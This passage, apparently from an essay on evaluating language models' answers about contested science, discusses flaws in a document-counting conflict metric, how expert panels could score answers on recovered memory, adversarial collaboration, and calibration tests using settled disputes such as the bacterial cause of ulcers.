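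ConflictScore treats all documents equally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier food additive example, ten pages rely on one review and two separate trials contradict it, so the share of documents contradicting "the additive is safe" is 2 out of 12, or 0.17. If the ten pages counted as one document, the share would be 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The manufacturer could therefore improve the score of an answer that only states "it's safe" by having more websites repeat the review.

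The method can also encourage false balance. If a tobacco company's paper is among the documents, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer counts as conflicted, and an answer that states it plainly gets a worse score. ConflictScore can detect false certainty but cannot penalise unnecessary hedging.

### Choosing the panel

The signed error avoids this by using a panel's judgement instead of a count of documents. But advocacy can shape experts' views too. Kassin's eyewitness experts (22% of whom accepted repression) and Radcliffe and Patihis's mental health professionals (about 78%) can stand in for two panels, although the surveys used different wording and are more than twenty years apart. The table scores the three sample answers about repression against each panel, using rough guesses for the support each answer conveys:

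| Answer | Support conveyed | Memory experts (*p* = 0.22) | Therapists (*p* = 0.78) | Average (*p* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A discredited myth" | 0.05 | +0.17 | Wrong side | +0.45 |
| "Experts disagree" | 0.50 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| "Little good evidence" | 0.20 | +0.02 | Wrong side | +0.30 |

The qualified answer is nearly perfect according to one panel but on the wrong side according to the other. Averaging the panels' views doesn't solve this, because "experts disagree" then gets a perfect score.

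A panel drawn from both camps prevents either from setting the standard alone. Testers shouldn't average the panel's views, though, because an interested party could then pull every answer towards the middle by funding enough dissenters to form a camp. The American Psychological Association's panel on recovered memory split but still agreed on some points. With a panel like this, testers could hold models to the statements both camps accept and, for the rest, report how far an answer is from each camp's view. This would not correct a mistake that both camps share, such as the old belief that acid caused ulcers.

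Another approach is *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. If Andrews and Brewin had settled the coding rules with Murphy's team before the shopping centre interviews, they could have avoided much of the argument over 35% and 4%. Such projects give a panel better evidence, but they take years and need willing opponents. They also don't always change minds. In a study published in 2025, supporters of two theories of consciousness worked together to test both. The results contradicted parts of each theory, but neither camp abandoned its own.

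Asking a panel about one claim at a time also helps. Brewin and the sceptics sound far apart on "recovered memory", but they would probably give similar ratings to the separate claims about forgetting and repression. The wording of the labels also matters. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tests models on single claims and uses "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that lack evidence, which are very different verdicts on repression. Its reference labels can also be incomplete or out of date if the databases that supply them are, a serious problem when a retraction comes eight years late. Even when every claim in an answer is correct, the answer can mislead by what it leaves out, as the food industry's exercise studies did.

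Testers can use scientific disputes that have since been settled to score answers without relying on a panel's opinion. A tester could give a model only the papers on stomach ulcers available in 1980, ask how likely it is that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and compare the reply with what researchers later established. Igoe and colleagues did something similar when they scored models against withheld experimental results. Current models' training data includes the answer about ulcers, so the tester would have to disguise the disease or use a model trained only on older text.

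One such case proves little, because a model that favoured the bacterial explanation might simply favour outsiders. A better test would cover many disputes and check whether about 80% of the claims to which the model gives 80% support turn out to be true. These disputes would have to include the many in which dissenters were wrong, which historians write about less often than the few in which they were right. The test works only for settled disputes. The origin of Covid-19 may never be settled, so a tester still needs a panel for questions like that.
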